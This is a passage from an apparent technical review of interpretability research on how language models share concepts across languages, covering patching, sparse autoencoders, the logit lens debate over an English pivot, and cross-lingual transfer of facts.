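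There is little sign that the model went through a long period of having only language-specific concepts before merging them. To check for this, the researchers also patched in states from prompts that copied an English word. When the answer had to be in English, these states worked best at first, but the multilingual averages were not far behind. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, the English states did no better than the averages and sometimes did worse.

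A concept also has to connect to the words of the output language, and how well it did so varied much more. Patching helped most when the answer was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. The input language mattered less, as expected if the inserted state replaces most of what the model has taken from the input word. With Swahili, which was not in the training data, the results still fluctuated considerably. Results were worse for rare words than for common ones, and for the rarest words in French and Spanish, patching produced more errors than it removed.

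Native speakers of the output languages classified the errors and found that more were partly right than completely wrong. The partly right answers included "drink" for "liquor", "dress" for "skirt", and the right word in the wrong grammatical form. A vague concept seems to narrow the model's choice to related words without determining the exact one.

In the last tenth of training, exact matches increased while the share of synonyms stayed about the same. Körner and colleagues attribute the improvement to the developers' new use of translations among many languages, since most earlier translations had English on one side. That is plausible, but the developers also raised the share of books, encyclopedia articles and other high-quality text from 9% to about 34% at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

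The researchers repeated some of the tests on OLMo 2 7B, which its developers trained on text meant to be English. It had picked up other languages from the non-English text that remained in the data. Patching also worked on OLMo, though less well than on EuroLLM, and copied English states generally worked better than the multilingual averages.

### Grammar, and a whole circuit

Grammar is a harder case for shared concepts than nouns are. Most languages have a word for "book", but languages mark number, tense and gender in very different ways, and some do not mark them at all. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for shared grammatical features in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, using text in 23 languages.

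They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

hidden state ≈ constant + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for nearly all features. The researchers also trained a probe for every combination of language and grammatical category, such as past tense in Turkish, and identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

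The overlap between languages, again measured as the shared features divided by all those in either set, reached 50% for some categories. At that level, two languages share about 21 of each language's 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The amount of overlap was similar in Aya, whose developers aimed for a balance of languages, and Llama, which was trained mostly on English.

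Removing all the features shared by two or more languages reduced the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small set of very general features. But the researchers had chosen these features because the probes depended on them, so the drop in accuracy is mostly evidence about the probes. The autoencoders may also overstate the sharing, because they learned their features from mostly English text and may have learned few that are specific to Turkish or Hebrew. The researchers did check that the autoencoders could reconstruct text in other languages.

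A translation experiment provides better evidence because it changes what the model writes. Brinkmann and colleagues changed the level of a single feature while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to turn a present-tense sentence into the past or a singular into a plural, usually without affecting other grammatical categories. For some categories, one feature was not enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength of the change for each category and language, and the model sometimes produced nonsense.

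Lindsey and colleagues traced a complete circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from question to answer. The computation for their sentences about the opposite of "small" has an operation (find the opposite), an input (small) and an output language, and they replaced each of these in turn.

When researchers replaced the model's features for antonyms with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, whether English, French or Chinese. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. When they replaced the early features that identify the language, the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

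Replacing antonyms with synonyms began to work at about the same strength in every language, roughly four times the normal level. If the French circuit had only resembled the English one, features from an English prompt would probably have needed greater strength to work in French. Three versions of one sentence are a small sample, but they show several shared parts working together, whereas the translation experiments moved one concept at a time.

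### Would any compressed model do this?

A model has a limited number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to use for all the languages it learns. Learning what a plural is 23 separate times would be wasteful, as Brinkmann and colleagues themselves point out. A sceptic could argue that any model under this pressure will reuse parts across languages, so the overlap is no evidence of shared concepts.

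Models can save capacity by using one neuron for several unrelated purposes. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. English and Korean both activate this neuron, but that doesn't show that they have a concept in common. Counts of shared neurons can therefore overstate how many concepts languages share.

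But this kind of crowding would also produce overlap between unrelated texts. Lindsey and colleagues found more overlap between paragraphs and their translations than between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, and attribute the difference to shared meaning. Brinkmann and colleagues found that two different grammatical categories shared, on average, only 14% of their multilingual features. Singular and masculine shared 41%, but many languages mark both with the same word or ending, as French does with *il*. Crowding would also make it hard to replace "small" with "hot" without disturbing the language or the search for an opposite.

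In the one comparison available, Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The increase was especially large between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, so similar spelling can't account for it. This suggests that models don't share concepts only to save space, because a model with more space should then share less. Even if saving space were the reason, the shared concepts would still exist.

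This comparison covers only two models, and the smaller one may have been worse at Chinese. Still, it makes it unlikely that a shortage of space fully explains why models share concepts across languages. A better guess is that a model has to learn a language fairly well before it can use what that language has in common with others.

Brinkmann and colleagues also warn that shared features may introduce biases when two languages use the same category differently or attach different associations to it. For example, Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and a noun may be masculine in one language and feminine in another. More language-specific features would reduce the risk of bias but take up more parameters, and the researchers don't know where the best balance lies.

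## Is the shared representation neutral between languages, or is it English?

The patching experiments suggest that models share concepts across languages, but these concepts might be neutral between languages or close to English words. Most of the evidence on this question comes from one tool, the logit lens, and much of the disagreement is about how to interpret its output.

### Reading the middle layers

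A language model normally uses its unembedding matrix once, after the last layer. But hidden states have the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply the matrix earlier and see which tokens come out. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in 2020. If h(ℓ) is the rescaled hidden state after layer ℓ and uᵢ is the matrix's row for token i, the lens gives that token the score

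sᵢ(ℓ) = uᵢ · h(ℓ)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities as usual. At the last layer, these are the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, they are roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives *fleur* ("flower") and leaves the Chinese blank. The prompt contains no English. In the 7B model, the most likely token at the final layer is the correct character, 花, but in the middle layers it is "flower".

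The largest version, Llama 2 70B, has 80 layers, which fell into three phases when it translated into Chinese:

| Layers | Uncertainty of the readout | Token energy | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

The lens returns little more than noise in the first half of the network, where the uncertainty is close to the maximum of about 15 bits, reached when all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Token energy measures how closely a hidden state lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those rows line up with one another.

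English also came first when Llama 2 filled a gap in a sentence or translated into Estonian, and in another model, Mistral 7B. The exception was a task in which Llama 2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, where the probability of Chinese rose at least as fast as that of English. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary is responsible, because every Chinese word in the test had its own token, compared with 13% of the Russian words. If so, some of the detour through English results from how the vocabulary splits words.

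### Two readings of "flower"

Llama 2 may translate *fleur* into English and then into Chinese, which would make English a real pivot language. Or its middle layers may hold a concept that belongs to no language, in which case the lens returns "flower" because it can only return tokens and the English one is nearest to the concept. That could easily happen in a model trained on almost 700 times as much English as Chinese, since training would have tied English tokens to concepts most closely.

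A toy example shows why the lens alone can't distinguish between these. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first is how strongly it represents the concept of a flower, the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese, and the third represents something about the context. Let the row for "flower" be (2, 1, 0) and the row for 花 be (1, −2, 0). The rows have the same length, but the English one is more strongly linked to the concept because its first number is larger.

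| Hidden state | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 4), leaning English | 7 | 1 | 0.998 |
| (3, 0, 4), neutral | 6 | 3 | 0.95 |
| (3, −2, 4), leaning Chinese | 4 | 7 | 0.05 |

The neutral state has nothing English in it, yet the lens gives the English word a probability of 95%. The third number is the largest, but it doesn't affect the lens's output because neither row uses it.

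Wendler and colleagues favor a reading in which the model works with concepts, but those concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. Token energy gives this some support. It jumps when the model's prediction becomes a Chinese word, as expected when a hidden state turns into an output. If the model had first produced an English word in the same way, token energy should also have jumped around layer 41, but it stayed flat. So the middle layers probably don't contain a finished English translation, though they might still be strongly biased towards English.

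The two readings imply different outcomes for words that English doesn't distinguish. If the model converted *fleuve* into the word "river" before translating it into another language, it would lose the difference between a *fleuve* and a *rivière*. If it instead used a concept that is only close to "river", it could keep the difference. Such words would be a better test than "flower", which has a simple equivalent in all three languages.

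### The case for English

Schut and colleagues make the strongest case that models work in English, using whole sentences instead of single words. They had models continue a text and checked whether the English equivalent of each new word appeared in the lens. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English equivalents appeared before the small words *du* and *le*. In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote *kweken* ("grow"), so the model may even plan ahead in English.

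Schut and colleagues then had each of four models write 720 sentences. The figures for Mandarin are the easiest to interpret because Chinese characters can't be confused with English words, whereas a word like *water* could be either Dutch or English.

| Model | Languages in training, as listed by Schut and colleagues | Mandarin words with an English stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
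| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

English appeared less in models trained on more languages, but a comparison of four models that differ in many other ways can't establish the cause. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may also rely more on English. Aya doesn't fit that explanation, because it has half as many parameters as Llama but showed the least English of the four.

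Nouns and verbs had an English stage much more often than articles and prepositions did, at least in Llama and Aya. This difference weakens the case that the shared representation is English, because a model that drafted its sentences in English would presumably draft "the" and "of" too. If the middle layers instead hold concepts, one would expect English nouns and verbs but few articles, which carry little meaning and depend on the grammar of the output language.

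The steering experiments are harder to explain away, because they change what the model writes. To steer a model towards love, for example, researchers subtract one hidden state from another and add the difference while the model is running:

v = h("love") − h("hate")

h ← h + γv

where γ sets the strength. Schut and colleagues made such vectors for 72 target words from sentences in five languages, then tried to get each word into text in a chosen language. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that if the space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

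That doesn't quite show that the shared representation is English. The models were trained on far more English than any other language, so they probably represent English words more precisely. An English vector could be the best available estimate of a concept that all languages share. Schut and colleagues themselves found that vectors for the same concept in different languages were fairly similar, and that part of the difference came from a separate language component.

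### A shared hub for text, code and sums

In a similar experiment, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found no clear advantage for English in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They took the difference between Llama 3's representations of "Good" and "Bad", or of the matching Spanish or Chinese words, and added it to the model's activations while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The English pair shifted the sentiment about as well as the pair in the text's own language. Making a text more positive is easier than making a particular word appear in it, which may explain why Schut and colleagues got a different result.

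The hypothesis is named after a theory in neuroscience that one region of the brain combines information from the different senses. Wu and colleagues propose that a model likewise maps all its kinds of input into one space, and that this space can be partly read through the lens in the model's main training language. They ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through four models. A sentence and its translation had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

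They found the same thing with inputs that aren't sentences. Inside a Python list, the token after a comma is normally the next item, but in Llama 2's middle layers the state after the comma was closer to the English word "and". In arithmetic, the state for "5+3" resembled the state for "five plus three". It also resembled the state for "two plus six" more than the states for expressions with a different value, although "5+3" and "two plus six" have no number in common.

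Wu and colleagues' best intervention uses sums. After "4=1+", a model should write 3. They added the difference between the states for the English words "two" and "three" so that the model would write 2 instead. It then had to write "+1" to make the equation true, giving "4=1+2+1". At the right strength, this worked in over 90% of cases. The model had used the altered number in a further calculation, so the English words had done more than make one token more likely.

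Results for images were less consistent. In LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, the representation of a patch of plain colour was closest to the English name of that colour at most slightly over 20% of the time.

These results are good evidence that models have a shared space, and it seems unlikely that Llama 2 translates Python lists into English. But the interventions on sums and code all used English words, so they show only that English gives access to the space. They would work just as well if the space were centred on English.

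### Models trained on less English

Models whose main language isn't English, or that have no main language, should help answer this question. If English has no special role, a model's main language should appear in the lens in place of English. If a model with no main language still has a shared space, that space doesn't depend on a pivot language.

Wu and colleagues found the reverse of the usual pattern in Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese. When it processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens, and English tokens became closer only in the final layers. They also tested BLOOM, whose training languages were relatively balanced. No language clearly dominated its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, yet translations had similar hidden states there. This should not happen if BLOOM worked in English or any other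 actual language. However, the similarity is only a correlation, and BLOOM is an older and weaker model. It did little better than chance when Wu and colleagues tested whether models matched sentences to formal statements of who did what to whom.

A model may also have more than one possible pivot language. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 with two models made for Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 with extra training on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. On Japanese tasks, Llama 2 used English in its middle layers, while Swallow used a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp showed almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences. Its middle layers leaned towards English when it filled gaps in French, and towards Japanese when it filled gaps in Chinese.

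So LLM-jp has no single inner language. But a neutral concept doesn't fully explain the result either, since a concept that was the same for every task should always lie nearest to the same word. The hidden state probably also contains information about the language of the answer, which would draw it towards words in related languages.

Further training can strengthen or weaken this pattern. *Getting More from Less* (2024) reports no English stage in Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a clear one in Mistral 7B. The English stage in Mistral became stronger after training that linked Swahili and Hindi to English. *OpenSeal* (2026) tracked models through additional training and tested them on filling gaps in Chinese sentences. In a model trained on multilingual text, the probability of Chinese rose sharply in the later layers while that of English fell. This shift happened earlier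 and more abruptly than in a model trained only on pairs of translations.

Newer tests on models from China gave less clear results than the one on Baichuan-2. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to Qwen 3 and found many Chinese tokens. But Chinese and Japanese share so many characters that the researchers could only compare English with everything else, and they call their results suggestive. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* ranks models by how well they answer questions in many languages. When the models translated between two languages other than English, English was a strong competitor in Llama 2, weaker in Aya 23 and weaker again in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

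### Retraining the same model with different shares of English

These models differ in much more than their training data. To isolate the effect of that data, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Four small models had the same 12-layer design, and English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90% of their training text. The rest was split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fifth model was trained without English. The researchers built the vocabulary from equal amounts of all five languages so that it would not favour English.

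A cross-layer transcoder is the kind of stand-in that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku. It turns the hidden state at each layer into a list of features z(ℓ), most of which are zero. Each feature can then contribute to the feed-forward step at its own layer and at every later layer:

feedforward(k) ≈ constant + Σ D(ℓ→k) z(ℓ), summed over all layers ℓ up to k

Each table D holds the contributions from features at layer ℓ to layer k. Training adjusts the tables until the sum comes close to the model's real feed-forward output. Researchers can then trace how one feature influences another, through to the answer.

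Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly it responded to the five languages. If pₗ is the share of its active text sequences that are in language l, the score is

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, one that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end, regardless of the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6.

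A shared middle stage therefore doesn't require English. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture, which seems too strong because the pattern was missing from their 4-layer models. The score can't rule out a bias towards English in the model trained on 90% English data, because a feature could respond to all five languages and still lie nearest to an English word.

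In the last layers, a few features were active on at least half of the tokens in one language. When the researchers switched off one language's features and added another's, words in the second language moved well up the model's ranking. To get exactly the right word, they usually had to change more features or try several strengths.

The share of English mattered more for the quality of the answers. The models had to complete "The opposite of 'men' is" in each language. At 90% English, the Arabic version did not activate the group of features linking men and women, and the model failed. The group appeared once the share of English fell to 50%, and adding it artificially to the 90% model produced the right answer in Arabic. Even at 20%, English activated the relevant features most strongly. Part of the reason is that the vocabulary splits Arabic words into more pieces, 89% of which have no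 meaning on their own, compared with 58% for English. The first few layers have to put the words back together first.

Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between English features and those specific to other languages grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English rose. These figures are hard to accept as they stand, because the paper's definition requires at least half of the sequences that activate a language-specific feature to be in that language. A feature could therefore belong to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each.

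### How much of the English is real?

Some of the English in the middle layers evidently comes from the lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* also used a probe that ignores the vocabulary. It groups hidden states from known languages into clusters, then checks which cluster a new state falls into. On questions in ten languages other than English, this probe found less English than the lens did and more of the question's own language. But the clusters come from the language of the input, so the probe will tend to find that language wherever a trace of it remains. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* includes no interventions and leaves open which method is right. (The Jacobian lens avoids part of the problem by estimating which words a state makes likelier later on.)

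The tuned lens refines the logit lens by learning a correction for each layer that makes its readout match the model's final prediction. It shows much less English than the logit lens. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because a tool trained to predict the final Chinese word would hide any English stage that existed.

Still, some of the English seems to be real. Qian and Scherrer used the lens to look for English function words, such as articles and prepositions, while a model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk. The combined probability of these words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. Closeness between concepts and English words can't explain this rise, because there is no reason for the concept of a flower to lie near "the". The rise fits better with the patching results, in which a push towards English appeared whatever the sentence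 was about. Some of the effect may have carried over from the prompt, though, since the source text was English.

The best guess is that the middle layers of a model trained mostly on English contain concepts that work across languages and a default towards answering in English. In the toy example, the second number would be somewhat above zero. Schut and colleagues saw a similar default in Llama, which was most likely to answer in English when they blended its German and English states for a fact.

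The concepts may also carry assumptions from the main training language. Zhong and colleagues asked models a small set of questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month the Japanese school year starts. The middle layers produced answers that fitted the culture of the model's main language, and later layers moved towards the right answer for the country in the question.

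## Is a fact learned in one language available in all the others?

A model may have concepts of Canada and Ottawa that are shared across languages and still fail to connect them when asked in Chinese for Canada's capital. If it stored each fact once and used particular languages only to read the question and write the answer, it would answer equally well in every language. Researchers test this with parallel questions, which ask for the same facts in many languages.

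### Equal accuracy, different facts

Suppose a model answers ten questions in English and in Korean. It gets questions 1 to 6 right in English and questions 4 to 9 right in Korean. Its accuracy is 60% in both languages, but only questions 4, 5 and 6 are right in both. A consistency score shows the difference. One version divides the number of questions right in both languages by the number right in at least one:

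consistency = 3 / 9 = 33%

If the model looked up the same six facts whatever the language, the score would be 100%.

Some agreement between languages is due to chance. If a model had 60% accuracy in each of two languages and stored its facts entirely separately in each, it would on average get 3.6 out of 10 questions right in both languages and 8.4 right in at least one, for a score of 43%. At 90% accuracy, the same calculation gives 82%. A more accurate model therefore looks more consistent even if its languages share no facts.

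Poor translation and marking can also create false differences between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) corrected both in a multilingual maths test. Changing the marking alone raised Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali from 45% to 86%.

Even when a model's answers really agree across languages, it may have learned the fact separately in each one. Texts in every major language give Paris as the capital of France, for example. To test whether a fact learned in one language is available in others, researchers need facts that appeared in only one language in the training data.

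### "Ottawa" in the middle layers, "Toronto" in the answer

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, looked for the layer at which recall goes wrong. Their dataset, KLAR, has 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations such as a country's capital or a person's native language. They left out relations with several right answers, such as which countries border a given country. They graded the whole answer, not just its first token.

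The study tested Llama 2 7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model, in seven. Llama 2 got 71% of answers right on average, from 81% in English to 54% in Chinese. BLOOM averaged 43%. Answers were less consistent between languages with different scripts. More than half of the questions are about the capital, continent or official language of a place, and many of those facts probably appeared in the models' training data in several languages. The study is therefore more useful for finding where models fail than for showing whether a fact learned in one language is available in others.

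The researchers used the logit lens to track the right answer's rank at each layer, both in English and in the language of the question. In Llama 2, both versions began to climb around layer 12. From about layer 28 of 32, the English version fell while the other kept climbing. BLOOM showed the same pattern, with the climb starting around layer 15 and the split around layer 19.

They also compared hidden states across languages. States for different relations, such as capitals and official languages, separated around layer 9. In Llama 2, states for different answers to the same kind of question separated starting at layer 12, while states for the same question in two languages stayed similar until layer 28. The model seems to identify the relation in question first, then find the answer, and then put it in the right language.

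When the final answer was wrong, the right answer had usually still risen in the middle layers, but a wrong answer in the question's language overtook it near the end. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers and then wrote the Chinese for "Toronto". Wang and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly at the switch into the output language.

But "Toronto" is an odd translation error. If the model had selected Ottawa but lacked the Chinese word for it, it might garble the name, but there is no obvious reason it would write the name of another Canadian city. The lens can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Toronto may already have been nearly as likely as Ottawa, with a Chinese name that was easier to produce. Or the last layers may contain associations learned from Chinese text, which would mean the model stores some factual knowledge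 by language after all.

The researchers also identified the languages of the ten most likely tokens at each layer. In Llama 2's middle and upper layers, these tokens were mostly English, as in earlier tests. In the same layers of BLOOM, whose training text was 31% English, they came from a mixture of mainly Latin-script languages, including English, French and Spanish. Within each model, the mixture was similar regardless of the question's language, which is consistent with a stage shared across languages. The proportions are rough because the language of a single token is hard to identify.

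If the last layers introduce the errors, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a single linear step,

h(final) ≈ W h(n) + b

where h(n) is the hidden state at layer 30 in Llama 2 or layer 21 in BLOOM. They estimated W and b separately for each language, using 25 questions per relation that the model already answered correctly.

| | Llama 2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original model | 71.5% | 43.2% |
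| Accuracy, with the shortcut | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Accuracy, translating to English and back | 53.9% | 28.0% |
| Consistency, original model | 70.4% | 54.2% |
| Consistency, with the shortcut | 75.5% | 60.3% |

The shortcut works, but perhaps not for the reason given, because it also raised accuracy in English, from 81% to 85% in Llama 2 and from 47% to 58% in BLOOM. Llama 2's middle layers are already mostly English, so answers in English should need little translation. The shortcut must also be correcting something else, perhaps by fitting the kinds of answer these questions call for. The gain in consistency is also about what one would expect from the gain in accuracy. For two unrelated languages, raising accuracy from 71% to 76% would raise the score in the earlier example from about 56% to 61%.

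### Facts from a single Wikipedia

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests models on facts that Wikipedia covers in some languages but not others. For example, the Sarwadharma inscription, an artefact from eastern Java, had an article in the Indonesian Wikipedia but not in the Chinese or German ones. If a model can give the inscription's date in German, the knowledge probably came from Indonesian text.

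They took articles that existed in only one of 12 languages' Wikipedias in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year. Gemini wrote a question and answer from each article, and human annotators checked them. The result was 384 questions, each translated into the other 11 languages. The model has to answer from memory. The overall score is the share of cases in which it is right in both the source language and the target language. The transfer score counts only questions that it gets right in the source language:

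transfer = p(right in target language | right in source language)

| Model | Overall | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 77.0% |

The last row comes from Goldman and Shaham (2025), in a blog post that followed the paper.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) ran the test on newer models in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* and argue that the transfer score depends on overall accuracy as well as transfer. Suppose a model answers each question correctly half the time in every language. Transfer is perfect because the language makes no difference, but the transfer score is only 50%. If the model's accuracy rose to 90% in every language, the score would also rise to 90%, with no improvement in transfer.

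Their alternative is to ask each question ten times in each language and fit a line

t = m × s

where s is how often the model is right in the source language and t how often it is right in the others. The slope m is 1 if the language makes no difference. Between the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the transfer score rose from 53.5% to 61%, but the slope stayed at about 0.82. The larger model recalled facts more reliably without being better at carrying them across languages. Across 20 models, Bajpai and colleagues do find progress over time, and slower progress with size.

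A slope of 0.82 suggests that most facts are available across languages, though not equally. The slope may overstate how available they are, because a fact missing from the German Wikipedia can still appear elsewhere in German. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that they use Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data they can't inspect.

Results also varied greatly between languages. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer was 100% from German to Indonesian but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Indonesian is unrelated to German but uses the same alphabet, which suggests that script matters more than language family. A shared alphabet lets a model read and write many names unchanged, so the variation could come entirely from input and output. The Hindi results also support this explanation. Facts from Hindi sources transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, but facts from other languages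 transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time. If the model's Hindi facts were tied to Hindi, they should have been hard to retrieve in other languages.

### Failures on the way in

A model that has learned a fact in one language can still answer wrongly in another for three reasons. It may fail to connect the question to the fact, it may have stored the fact in a form it can access from only one language, or it may retrieve the fact but fail to express it. Only the second counts directly against shared storage, since a model with a single store of facts could often fail in the other two ways.

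Goldman and colleagues tested the first possibility by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Its overall score was 34.5% with the question alone and 35.3% when they told it to draw on other languages if useful. Naming the source language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. So in some cases the model had the fact but didn't recall it from the translated question alone.

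The score reached 94.3% when the article's text was included in the prompt in its original language. The model could evidently understand the question and connect it to a text in another language. The output stage could still account for some of the errors made without the text, because an answer is easier to write when it is already in the prompt.

Other methods also recover facts that a single question misses. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, improved recall in tests covering 17 languages by prompting models across languages. Consistency improved by more than the gains in accuracy could explain. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) attributes much of the gap to answers that vary from one attempt to the next. Combining several attempts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's transfer score between high-resource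 languages by 12 points but barely changed DeepSeek's, so this variation explains only some of the gap.

Lu and Eickhoff (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, traced failures inside models to two problems. Questions in other languages often failed to engage the recall mechanism that worked well in English, and models sometimes mistranslated the English answer after recalling it. Adding one vector for each problem raised accuracy by over 35 percent in the weakest language. The facts must have been in the model already, since a general-purpose vector can't supply them.

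### Facts tied to a language

Controlling a model's training data allows a stricter test than ECLeKTic. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had deleted 500 facts. They then asked it multiple-choice questions, each with five similar answers. For a person's place of death, for example, the wrong answers were cities from the same region.

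The researchers first deleted every sentence that contained both parts of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton. This wasn't enough, presumably because neighbouring sentences still linked the two, so they deleted every sentence that mentioned Einstein.

| Persian training text | Right in Persian, if right in English | Right in Persian, if wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
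| Complete | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Sentences with both parts deleted | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| All sentences about the subject deleted | 39.9% | 24.4% |

Guessing explains most of the 24.4% in the last row, so the best sign of transfer is the 15.5-point difference, which is real but modest. If the model guessed equally well on the facts it had answered correctly in English, only about a fifth of them transferred to Persian. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did no harm, so the smaller corpus doesn't explain the drop.

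Transfer was close to the guessing level for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, and about 50% for some of the most frequent ones. Facts about Persian culture tended to have rarer subjects, with a median of 284 mentions in the English text compared with 196,000 for the general facts, so the model had mostly not learned those facts in English either.

This may not be evidence against shared storage, because the deletions also removed the person's name in Persian script. The model may have stored Einstein's place of death in a shared form but failed to recognise his name in the question. When Oji and colleagues restored the names in neutral sentences, transfer fell to 35.6%. That is some evidence against this explanation, although they suspect that the repetitive sentences may themselves have done damage. The model had only 572 million parameters, and it learned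 English before Persian, which uses a different script. A large model trained on many languages together may do better.

A shared representation doesn't guarantee transfer between languages. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained models on moves from the board game Othello, written in several artificial languages. Even models that had learned a language-neutral representation did not necessarily transfer what they learned in one language to another. Training the models to produce output in a common form for all the languages led to both the neutral representation and the transfer.

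### Answers lost on the way out

*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* measures how often a model finds an answer and then fails to express it in the requested language. Its test covers 400 words, translated from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages by Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Using the logit lens, the researchers counted a word as solved if the right translation appeared in any intermediate layer they examined, in any language except the source. They then calculated

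share lost on the way out = (solved in the middle − right at the end) / wrong at the end

Suppose a model solves 74 of 100 words in its middle layers but gets only 35 right at the end. Of its 65 failures, 39 (60%) are words it had already solved in the middle layers. On average, such losses actually made up 59% of Llama's failures and 50% of Aya's. They were greatest for languages the models did not officially support. From Spanish to Marathi, they made up 91% of Llama's failures.

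With Telugu as the source language, Aya solved only about a quarter of the words even in the middle layers, so most of its failures came before the output stage. In a smaller test, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama solved about as many words in the middle layers as the 8-billion version but got more right in its final output. Larger models may improve partly by getting better at output.

The method probably exaggerates the losses, because a word counts as solved if any of several layers shows it in any of dozens of languages. The middle stage also depended partly on the output language. Aya's share of solved words was 33 percentage points lower when it translated from Spanish into Amharic than into English. The task also provides little evidence about how models store facts, because the prompt supplies the concept and the model doesn't have to recall a fact about it.

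### When the answer should depend on the language

Developers can train models to be more consistent across languages. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The gains from the method that improved consistency most didn't carry over to answers in the model's own words. Another method's gains carried over better, and it seemed to make the model's internal processing less language-specific. A model should clearly name the same capital of Canada in every language, but it's less clear that it should give the same answer to "When does the school year start?", since someone asking in Japanese probably wants to know when it starts in Japan, which is April.

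A model can give different answers to that question and still store each fact once. The language can serve as evidence about which country the user means:

p(answer | question, language) = Σ p(answer | question, country) × p(country | language)

where the sum runs over countries. The first term contains the facts, which are the same in every language. Only the second depends on the language. In Japanese it points almost entirely to Japan, but in Spanish it is divided among countries including Spain, where school starts in September, and Argentina, where it starts in March.

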